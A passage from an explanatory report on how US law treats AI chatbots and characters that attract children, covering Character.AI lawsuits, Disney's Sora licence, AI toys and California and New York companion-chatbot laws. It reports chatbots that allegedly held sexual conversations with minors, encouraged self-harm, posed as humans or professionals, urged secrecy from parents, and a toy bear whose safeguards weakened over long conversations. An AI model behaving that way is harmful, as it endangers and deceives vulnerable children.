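The case is back in the district court, which must reconsider the definition and age estimation on fuller evidence. It must also decide whether the rest of the law can stand without a blocked provision that gave companies 90 days to fix violations. Lawyers disagree about which side benefited more from the ruling. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that several of the most consequential provisions remain blocked. EPIC, which had filed a brief in the case, treats the ruling as a defeat for the industry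 in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*. Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* argues more modestly that legislators could learn from the ruling, with no guarantee that their laws would survive.

### The argument against penalising a style

A character's appearance and way of talking are both expression. If a company must check ages only because it drew its assistant as a duckling, the law makes the duckling more expensive to use than a plain logo. Some companies will choose the logo, and adults who liked the duckling will lose it. American courts ordinarily apply their strictest test to laws that single out speech for its content, requiring the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

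Two Supreme Court decisions support this argument. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Court considered a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. It held that federal law displaced the rule for cigarettes, and that the rule violated the First Amendment for cigars and smokeless tobacco. The justices accepted that preventing under-age tobacco use was an important aim, but in some places the ban would have removed nearly all outdoor advertising of a product that adults could lawfully buy. Advertising gets weaker protection than most speech, so a state might find it even harder to defend a restriction on a character that talks with adults inside a product.

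In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to children. It held that games are protected speech, like books and films, and that interactivity did not change this, since readers had long been able to choose how some stories unfold. California's studies found a correlation between violent games and aggressive feelings, but did not prove that the games harmed children. The state's expert had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny and Road Runner cartoons.

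*Brown* would be a serious obstacle to a law that kept a cute AI character away from children because of its style. The evidence that a childlike look harms anyone is weaker than the evidence California had about violent video games, and even the Joe Camel studies left causation unresolved. But the law in *Brown* stopped children from buying particular works. Letting everyone see the character while requiring the company to protect children's data is a milder burden.

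The Court in *Lorillard* also suggested that if studies had identified advertising practices that appealed to young people, a better-tailored law would have targeted only those practices. That could support a rule about cartoons, provided a state had good evidence that the cartoons in question attracted children. A general list of things children like, such as indicator E, is weaker evidence.

### The reply that safety duties regulate conduct

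California's lawyers answered that the coverage definition "does not regulate anything". They argued that it only identifies the businesses that must comply, and that the duties themselves govern conduct, such as limiting the data a business keeps. *Lorillard* also offers some support for this argument. The justices who rejected the advertising ban upheld rules that made shops keep tobacco where customers had to ask a salesperson for it, because those rules controlled access to a product rather than speech about it.

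The reply works well when the trigger is audience composition. A payment app with many teenage users would owe the same duties with or without a cartoon mascot, so the company could not avoid them by changing its style. The reply works less well for indicator E. If a cartoon alone triggers the duty, a company can avoid the duty by removing the cartoon, so the law puts pressure on expression even though the duty concerns data.

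In later social media cases, the outcome has also depended on the particular duty. California has a separate law on "addictive" feeds, which NetChoice challenged in another case of the same name. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that a rule about showing children the number of likes on posts was probably unconstitutional, but did not find this for a rule that put children's accounts in private mode by default. In August 2026, a California judge refused to block the feeds law. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), the judge saw personalised feeds for children as a "mirror" of users' own interests, not as protected speech.

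That reasoning may not apply to AI characters. A feed selects other people's posts based on what a user has looked at, whereas a company writes its mascot's jokes, moods and turns of phrase into the product. The comparison with a mirror fits better where users rebuild the character themselves.

Other courts have also become more receptive to laws about children online. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, ruled for the state in a case over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts by Masnick and Gellis, includes a sharp attack on the decision as the product of a moral panic about social media.

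The rulings support the conduct argument for laws that apply based on who uses a service and require age estimates or privacy protections, but not for duties that make a company judge whether content is harmful. They also leave open whether a cartoon alone can trigger a law. A general chatbot would be a poor test of that question, because many children use such products and California could rely on indicators B and F without mentioning the mascot. The tax company would be a better challenger, because if it could show that no child had ever opened its software, California would have little besides the duckling mascot to justify the burden.

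## Character.AI, Sora and AI toys: characters made or licensed by others

The tax company drew its own duckling, so it was clearly responsible for it. When users, film studios and model suppliers each contribute to a character, any of them can say the others are responsible if it attracts children.

### How Character.AI's characters are made

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with AI characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and both founders on January 8, 2026. His complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), describes how the product works and what the state thinks is wrong with it.

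To make a character, a user gives it a name, a description and some sample dialogue. The model uses these and the conversation so far to predict what the character would say next. Users can publish their characters for others to talk to (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). By August 2025, the site reportedly had more than 100 million characters, some made by the company and others by users.

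Suppose a user enters a cartoon puppy's name, a note that he is brave and loves his friends, and three lines of dialogue, perhaps fifty words in all. The company's model then generates everything else the puppy says to everyone who opens the chat.

The company also chooses what to promote. Kentucky alleges that it creates characters to follow demand and market trends, including characters for brand campaigns and holidays, and that this attracts and retains users, including children. In August 2025, the company launched a social feed for sharing characters. Its chief executive said software, a safety team and users would all help moderate it.

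Promotion makes it harder for a company to call a character someone else's. If Character.AI put the user's puppy at the top of its feed, it would have chosen the puppy, much as HoYoverse chose which streamers to pay. Copyright law gives weight to such choices. Disney and other studios sued MiniMax, alleging that it had advertised its video generator, Hailuo AI, with their characters. According to Dickstein and Seivers (2026), the court in *Disney Enterprises Inc v MiniMax* found this sufficient for a claim that MiniMax had induced its users to infringe. The ruling was on the pleadings and concerned copying, but its reasoning would also suit a child-safety law, because a company that advertises with a preschool character can hardly say that only its users wanted the character there.

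### What Kentucky alleges

The complaint alleges that some of the chatbots are characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and that the site's characters "were designed to entice children", whether the company or its users made them.

That is a broad claim about user-made characters, since the person who makes a Bluey chatbot may be a parent, a teenager making a joke or an adult fan. The public version of the complaint does not specify who made the preschool characters, how many children talked to them or whether the company promoted them. The characters' presence is a design signal, and quite a strong one for *Paw Patrol*, but it is poor evidence of what the developer intended.

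The evidence about the audience is better, though much of it is redacted. The complaint puts the product's monthly users at more than 20 million and alleges that the company tracks US usage by age group, including users who have said they are under 13. The next passage, which seems to have given the numbers, is blacked out. Kentucky had agreed to redact material from documents the company marked as confidential.

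Ten months later, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a press release from Oregon's justice department, reported that Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of them, about one in ten, belonged to registered minors. The true share was probably higher, because until late 2025 the company relied on the birth date users typed in.

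Much of Kentucky's complaint is about the company's promises. Shazeer said in January 2023 that the product would be "super super" helpful to lonely or depressed people. A year later, the company said on its website that the product should never produce responses likely to harm anyone. In October 2025, its chief executive spoke of building "the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes." Kentucky says the company made such claims while its chatbots were having sexual conversations with minors and encouraging self-harm.

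The complaint makes five legal claims:

| Count | Main allegation |
|---|---|
| I. Consumer Protection Act | The company presented the product as safe and age-appropriate despite knowing about harmful conversations with minors |
| II. Same Act, children's data | It knew that chatbots imitating friendship would attract and keep under-age users, and profited from what they disclosed |
| III. Consumer Data Protection Act | It processes children's data without verifiable parental consent |
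| IV. State privacy protections | It stored children's chats and statements about their health without parental consent or enough security |
| V. Unjust enrichment | It should give up the money it made from minors' data and subscriptions |

Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, $2,000 for each wilful violation of the Consumer Protection Act, and the company's profits from the alleged conduct. The state also calls the product "defective and unreasonably dangerous", which is product-liability language, but none of the five counts in its complaint is a product-liability claim.

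### Appeal and conduct in the case

Kentucky's complaint uses characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* to describe the product, but none of its five counts mentions those shows. The counts rest on what the chatbots said to minors, what the company told parents and what it did with the data, so all five could go ahead without any reference to children's television.

Count II comes closest to treating attraction as part of the wrong, but the attraction it describes comes from how a chatbot behaves, specifically its imitation of friendship, empathy and trust. A chatbot could behave this way without a picture.

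The deaths the complaint describes also have little to do with preschool characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, a television drama for adults, and died by suicide in 2024. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. The chatbot she was closest to was Hero, from the video game *Omori*. Two others that allegedly had sexual conversations with her, Kaeya and Cyno, share their names with characters in the video game *Genshin Impact*.

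The families complained about how the characters behaved, and the harm alleged in these cases came from long, intimate conversations. A regulator looking for soft toys and cartoon puppies would have missed the *Game of Thrones* character, though it might have noticed the other three, which come from games with cartoon-style art.

The attorneys general of other states have also concentrated on conduct. Forty of them filed a joint notice in the company's bankruptcy case in October 2026, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) listed their main concerns, which were that the chatbots had posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use drugs, commit crimes and hide things from their parents. The announcement mentions children's cartoon characters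 only as one of several kinds of chatbot on the site.

### Whose words they are

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Character.AI's characters fit this law awkwardly, because a user defines each character but the company's model generates its dialogue.

Kentucky argues that Section 230 does not apply. The company controls the model's training and safety filters, so in the state's view the replies are the company's own content. The state also says it is suing over the company's design decisions and safety claims, which no user made.

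This argument is strong for the replies, since the user who described the cartoon puppy did not write a sexual message that the puppy sent to a child eight months later. It is weaker for the puppy's name, picture and basic personality, which the user did provide.

This is a serious difficulty for a law triggered by character design. The user may have contributed the features most likely to attract a young child, and the company has its best defence for what users contribute. The company's model produces the behaviour most likely to hurt the child. A state would therefore find it easier to hold Character.AI responsible for how the puppy talks than for his being a puppy, unless the company had made or promoted him.

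Families have also sued Character.AI, including Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, who sued Google as well. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided who was responsible for the characters.

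### The company's limits on minors

Character.AI added restrictions as the lawsuits and reports accumulated. In December 2024, it said that minors would see only characters its safety team had reviewed, and that they could no longer create public ones. In March 2025, it gave parents a weekly summary of how long their teenager spent on the site and with which characters. The summary did not include the conversations, and a teenager could avoid it by changing the email address on the account, according to press reports that Kentucky cites.

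The largest change came in October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats by late November and begin using age assurance. Under-18s could still make videos and use a feature called Stories, in which they set up a scenario between characters. Giella quotes the company as calling the changes "extraordinary steps" that were in many ways more conservative than those of its competitors.

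Kentucky considers the changes inadequate because, it says, children can get round the age checks and Stories can include explicit relationships and violence. The complaint also cites a December 2025 *60 Minutes* broadcast, for which researchers logged in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue chatting. The company told the programme that it had always prioritised safety for all users.

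The new limit applies to every character, so a teenager can no longer have an open-ended chat with Bluey or with a historical figure. The company had to find out which users were children, which Kentucky says it has failed to do, but it did not have to decide which characters appeal to children.

### Disney objects, then buys a licence

In 2025, before Kentucky acted against Character.AI, Disney demanded that the company remove all Disney characters because some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children and were damaging Disney's reputation. Character.AI said it had removed the characters.

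A copyright owner can thus get a children's character taken down without proving that any child used it or waiting for a regulator. But copyright law protects the owner's interests, which only sometimes coincide with a child's. Nobody can send such a letter about a teddy bear character that a user invented, or about Winnie-the-Pooh as he appears in the first book, which is out of copyright in the United States. An owner can also license its characters to a product that child-safety groups consider unsuitable.

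Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Disney made the opening bid for some of the company's assets. The two companies had signed a services agreement on September 18, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

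The attorneys general worried about what a buyer would do with the platform. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) pointed out that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them. By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the auction of users' chats. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reported that one $10 million offer came from a company formed the day before it bid, and that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

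The auction turned out better for children's privacy than feared. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the company Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer worth over $32 million. Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The sales still needed the court's approval, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

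Excluding minors' accounts from the sale works only if the company knows which accounts belong to minors. The account of a 12-year-old who registered as 25 may be sold with the adults' accounts unless the newer age checks have identified her. The buyer says it will maintain high safety and privacy standards, but the attorneys general had a good point about voluntary limits. A legal duty triggered by the presence of children would apply to any owner of the platform, who could not drop it as they could a company policy.

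### Disney's characters in Sora

In December 2025, a few months after its demand to Character.AI, Disney agreed to license more than 200 Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* characters to OpenAI for three years. Users of Sora, OpenAI's app for generating short videos, would be able to put the characters in videos by typing a description. The licence did not cover actors' faces or voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

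Sora was for people aged 13 and over. Fairplay, a US group that campaigns against marketing to children, objected that Disney's characters would lure younger children to a product that was supposed to keep them out. OpenAI said it had age limits and parental controls, and in the joint announcement it committed to age-appropriate policies across the service.

Both could be right. A company can set a minimum age for its users, but offering Mickey Mouse still affects who tries to sign up, and he clearly appeals to young children.

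Adults like him too, and many of the Marvel and *Star Wars* characters have large adult audiences. So some of the 200 might have passed Britain's old gambling test of "particular appeal", but most of the famous animated ones would probably fail the present test of "strong appeal".

Responsibility is easier to assign for Sora's licensed characters than for characters on Character.AI. OpenAI and Disney negotiated a list of characters, so neither could say that an unknown user had introduced them. Disney also has years of evidence about who watches its films and buys its toys. A regulator could reasonably ask both parties for this kind of evidence before licensed characters launch.

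The licence would have shown that OpenAI could foresee interest from children under 13, though it would not have proved that OpenAI wanted them as users. Foreseeable interest supports a duty to check ages more carefully than by asking for a birth date. It would be a weaker reason to make every video on Sora suitable for a six-year-old.

No regulator decided the dispute. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and Disney did not go ahead with the investment.

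### AI toys

A company that sells a talking AI teddy bear for children would have little hope of arguing under COPPA that its service is not directed to children. But the model inside the toy may come from a company that does not allow young children to use its own chatbot.

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, obtained four AI toys marketed for children and talked with those it could get to work. Its researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects and adult subjects. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and how the toys reacted when a user wanted to stop playing.

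The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the researchers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in detail. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as a conversation went on, so a parent who tried one briefly in a shop might not have noticed a problem. Other toys were better at refusing or sending the user to an adult, though some urged the user to keep playing.

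These were small tests in which adults asked the questions, so they show that a toy can give such answers but not how often it gives them to children. A five-year-old is unlikely to ask a toy bear about fetishes but might well ask about matches, and even one detailed answer is a serious failure in a product sold to young children.

Kumma the bear looked suitable for a child, but its conversation was not. A rule about character design would have correctly identified children as its audience, but making the bear safer would have required a second rule about what it could say.

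### Should the model supplier have duties too?

After PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its toys, then put Kumma back on sale after what it described as a safety review.

OpenAI says that developers who use its models must follow its rules, which prohibit using the models to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, and that it acts against those who break them. On this view, the toy company has the main duty because it chose the customer, the character and the settings, while the supplier provides a general tool and withdraws it from developers who misuse it.

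In the Garcia case, Google said that it and Character.AI were separate companies, and that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and helped to build it into the product. Judge Conway let her pursue a claim against Google as the maker of a component part, but the case settled before Garcia had to prove that claim.

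Under American product-liability law, the maker of a non-defective component is not usually liable for a badly designed product that contains it. A company that sells batteries, for example, is not responsible for every toy that uses them. A component maker can be liable if the component is itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the product and this caused the product's defect.

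OpenAI could argue that a model fit for adults does not become defective because someone puts it in a toy bear. That argument is reasonable if the toy company concealed what it was making. But the comparison with batteries is limited, because the model generates every sentence the child hears. The supplier may also be able to detect from the conversations that young children are using a product, and can cut it off within hours, which few battery makers could do.

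There are still good reasons to leave most duties with the toy company. It knows the intended age and can test the finished toy. If every supplier were fully liable for every toy, some would refuse to supply children's products, and toy companies might turn to models that anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot switch off a dangerous toy and may never learn that it exists.

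COPPA divides responsibility for data between the toy company and its supplier, which is a useful starting point. But the supplier's liability depends on actual knowledge, so it benefits from not asking who the product is for. A legislature could remove that advantage by requiring suppliers to ask each developer whether its product is for children, and to apply stricter settings or refuse access if it is. A toy company might lie, but the supplier could check the answer against the company's shop page, which would probably show the toy with a child.

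## Companion chatbot laws and what triggers their duties

California and New York have passed laws on chatbots that behave like companions. The laws cover a product mainly because of how it converses, and their duties to children usually depend on the user's age. Only one of these laws, a California ban on toys containing companion chatbots, depends on whether a company designed the product for children.

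Twelve states, including California and New York, had passed consumer chatbot safety laws by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The California and New York laws are the most detailed, but their definitions differ enough to give different results for the same product.

### SB 243: a human-like chatbot and a known child

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, in October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing "anthropomorphic features" and sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

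The word "capable" makes the definition broad, so the law could cover an assistant built to answer email if it can also keep a lonely person company. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy group, expected some cases to depend on subjective interpretation.

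SB 243 excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

Under the law, a company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a protocol on suicide and self-harm for users of every age. But the original child-specific duties applied only when the company "knows" that a user is a minor. The company then had to tell the child that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

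This had the same weakness as the actual-knowledge test in COPPA. If a 13-year-old talked to a chatbot for three weeks before mentioning her age, the company might not have owed her any of the child-specific protections until then.

### Why the governor vetoed AB 1064

In the same month, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It covered chatbots that simulate "a sustained humanlike relationship" by remembering personal details, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of the bill and the veto, the bill would have barred companies from offering such a chatbot to children if it was "foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations, or putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or safety.

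In this bill, foreseeability applied to what the chatbot might do, not to whether children were likely to use the product, which is the test in Britain's Online Safety Act and California's design code.

Newsom supported the bill's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and that keeping them away from it would not prepare them.

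Industry opponents had similarly argued that a general chatbot could foreseeably give weight-loss tips that might help most people but harm a user with an undisclosed eating disorder. They also raised the case of a seven-year-old asking about Santa Claus, where a sensible answer might respect the child's beliefs. These are good objections to a rule that a chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of harm, since no developer can promise that a language model will never give a bad answer. They are weaker against a duty to take reasonable precautions, which California adopted the following year.

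### Adam's Law replaces the knowledge test

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law.

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but deletes the duties that depended on knowing a user was a minor. Instead, a company must either determine users' ages by methods set out in other California laws or give all users the main protections meant for children. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

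From then, a child's account must by default have no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and over. The company must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from behaving in certain ways towards a child, including:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
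- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often

None of the prohibited behaviours concerns a cute appearance. Telling a child "I love you" would be a problem even for a chatbot with a plain text interface, and a cartoon rabbit that never did so could comply. The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

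Under the law, a company that bans children from its companion app in its terms of service must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Most of the other duties apply only to companies that admit children. These rules apply whether or not the app's mascot looks like a toy.

### The toy ban and the word "designed"

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 867, which prohibits, until January 1, 2031, making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as any physical item "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with.

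Legislators changed that definition several times. The first draft, from the California State Senate (2025), covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children aged 12 or under. Legislators then raised the age limit to under 18, later replaced the test of the manufacturer's intention with one based on marketing and manufacture, and finally lowered the limit to under 16, according to the versions in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that the under-18 version would cover tutoring tools that children learn from by playing.

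Dropping the manufacturer's intention should make it harder for a company to avoid the ban by stating that its talking bear is for adult collectors. A prosecutor could point to the bear's design or its placement beside dolls in a shop. This comes close to using design as a trigger, but the ban also requires the bear to contain a companion chatbot. A bear on a phone screen is not covered because it isn't a physical product.

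### New York's list of unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of a companion is much wider than California's. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people use through speech or writing and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system need not simulate a relationship or meet anyone's social needs, so the definition seems to cover most general chatbots.

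The law then lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Some are obviously dangerous, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Others are ordinary habits of friendly chatbots:

- suggesting that it is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions"
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving what it presents as its personal opinion
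- asking about the user's emotions when the user has not raised them
- using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago

A company may provide these features only to users it has determined, by an acceptable method, are not minors. A user's statement is enough to establish that she is a child, but not that she is an adult. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

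The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows is under 18. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that this definition, in an earlier version, conflicted with the requirement to check every user's age. The two provisions do fit together awkwardly. In practice, the age check should decide most cases, because a company cannot lawfully offer the restricted features to a user whose age it has not checked, even if it does not know the user is a minor.

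Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour was unclear. This matters more in New York because the state's definition is broad. A homework assistant that tells a pupil "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might be offering a personal opinion, but few parents would consider that unsafe.

### Would the laws cover a cute assistant?

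Suppose a company gives its errand assistant a large-eyed cartoon duckling. The assistant books appointments and sorts email, and the company has given it a businesslike manner. The definitions treat it as follows:

| Law | What it covers | When duties to children begin | Would it cover the duckling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, as passed in 2025 | Chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | The company knows a user is a minor | Possibly, if it can also provide company |
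| AB 1064, vetoed | Chatbots that simulate "a sustained humanlike relationship" | At first, the company knows a user is a child; from 2027, it has not reasonably determined otherwise | No, unless it also asks about feelings and keeps up personal conversations |
| SB 1119 | Same definition as SB 243 | The user is a child, or the company has not determined the user's age | Possibly, as under SB 243 |
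| SB 867 | Toys for under-16s with a companion chatbot inside | Someone makes or sells the toy | No, because it is not a toy |
| New York's law | AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" | The user is a minor, or has not passed an age check | Yes, unless it can only discuss its task |

The duckling's face is somewhat relevant in California because a prosecutor could argue that it is an "anthropomorphic feature". But that argument would help show that the assistant could be a companion, not that it attracts children. A realistic picture of a middle-aged man would support the same argument, probably more strongly.

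Whether the duckling can discuss other subjects probably matters more. If it is part of tax software and can discuss only tax returns, California's exclusion for productivity tools may apply, and New York exempts efficiency, research and technical tools that cannot discuss other subjects. The same duckling in a general assistant that will talk about anything, including a bad day at school, does not qualify for the New York exemption. Its company would then have to avoid the unsafe features for anyone it had not identified as an adult.

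A company can be covered by the New York law without breaching it. An assistant shown as a duckling does nothing unsafe by telling a child that her dental appointment is on Thursday at ten. If it adds that it missed her all day, it suggests that it has human emotions, which the law lists as unsafe. The law could therefore restrict parts of character design, such as tone and manner of speech, without restricting the character's appearance.

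New York's attorney general can add other design features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. That power might extend to a duckling character that cries when a child tries to log off, but it would be harder to use against one that only looks sweet, because looking sweet does not simulate companionship.

### Why affection matters more than a cartoon face

Legislators were mostly responding to harm that happened in conversation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an early version of the bill, describes companion chatbots as tools that "simulate human connection". Supporters of AB 1064, including Common Sense Media, argued that companies deliberately simulate attachment and intimacy. They also argued that children are vulnerable because they readily treat humanlike technology as human and may not tell a simulated relationship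 from a real one.

On that account, a cartoon face is at most the beginning of the problem. A child may open an app because of a picture of a duckling, but it is the chatbot's replies that can discourage her from telling a teacher she is hurting herself, and those replies can adapt to what she has confided. A rule about childish drawings also would not have covered Sewell Setzer's companion, a *Game of Thrones* character.

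A chatbot's claim to be human is also false, and so is its claim to be lonely without a child. A court could check statements like these, but a drawing of a duck contains no claim to check. Legislators can prohibit such statements without deciding whether large eyes and soft fur appeal more to six-year-olds or to their parents.

A company can also change a chatbot's manner only on children's accounts. Supporters can fairly argue that this affects adults less than removing a mascot from the whole product. But a rule about what a chatbot may tell a child still restricts speech, so it remains open to free-speech objections.

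People disagree more about how to separate children from adults. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, favours parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms. But it criticises age verification, which it says legislators have copied from ineffective social media laws. A state that wants chatbots to be less affectionate only with children needs a way to tell which users are children. The alternative, which California permits, is to give everyone the children's version.

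### The federal inquiry and the bills in Congress

The Federal Trade Commission sent its September 2025 order on AI companions to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked who designs each character, how old its users are, how the companies approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after launch.

The FTC issued its order under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The order therefore set no test for when a character attracts children, although the answers could give the agency evidence for developing one. A list of the characters most popular with children under 13 would be better evidence of attraction than an official's opinion of how a character looks.

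In Congress, the GUARD Act and the KIDS Act take different approaches. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would bar minors from AI companions, which it defined by whether they simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. As in California, a chatbot's behaviour triggers the duties, but the GUARD Act would exclude minors from using these chatbots. The KIDS Act, from the House of Representatives, combines several children's online safety measures.

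The House and Senate have not agreed on an online child-safety law. The House passed a package of measures on June 29, 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously approved the separate Kids Online Safety Act, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The committee advanced four proposals in all, covering AI chatbots as well as addictive design. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

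### Eight states sue OpenAI

States can also act without a chatbot law. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and that the company had deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). One activist called this the most significant coordinated action by states yet against an AI company.

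Both allegations are about conduct, and neither, as Levy describes them, depends on a character that attracts children. To prove deception, a state would typically compare what a company told the public with what its product did. To prove that a chatbot hurt children, it would need evidence of conversations and their effects. A state could bring both claims over a chatbot with no character at all. Preschool characters had likewise been a background detail in Kentucky's case against Character.AI.

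Character design could still serve as evidence in such a case. If a company promised parents that its product was only for adults, a state might cite a plush mascot and a toy-shop promotion to argue that the promise was misleading, though liability would be based on the promise itself.

Under this route, a state does not have to show that the product meets a definition of a companion, but the harm has usually happened before the state sues. A general ban on deception also gives a company launching a new assistant less guidance than a rule against simulating romance with a child.

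### Do behaviour rules come too late?

Critics can object that behaviour-based triggers apply only after something else has drawn a child into a conversation. A rule on character design would try to influence the earlier choice, such as when a nine-year-old downloads an assistant because she likes its duckling character. She may have grown fond of the duckling by the time it says something prohibited.

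This objection is strong against the original SB 243, which let a company wait to act until it knew a user was a child. It is less convincing against the 2026 laws, because their duties concern behaviour but require work before the first conversation. SB 1119 requires a company to assess the risks to children before it launches or substantially changes a companion chatbot, and New York requires an age check before a user encounters any of the unsafe features.

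The objection still holds for children who are misclassified as adults. California's main method relies on age information from the operating system or app store. A nine-year-old using her mother's phone might therefore appear to be 38, and the assistant could offer her everything it offers an adult. A character popular with young children makes this more likely, but none of these laws requires a company to check ages more carefully because of its mascot.

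Companion chatbot laws may also miss an assistant that attracts children without acting as a companion. California's law would probably not apply to a duckling character that can only help with spreadsheets, even if many children use it. That gap is tolerable if the assistant can do nothing worse than make a spreadsheet error. It is more worrying if the assistant can spend money or send messages, because a child could do harm with it without thinking of it as a friend.

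## Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots: assistants with toy-like characters

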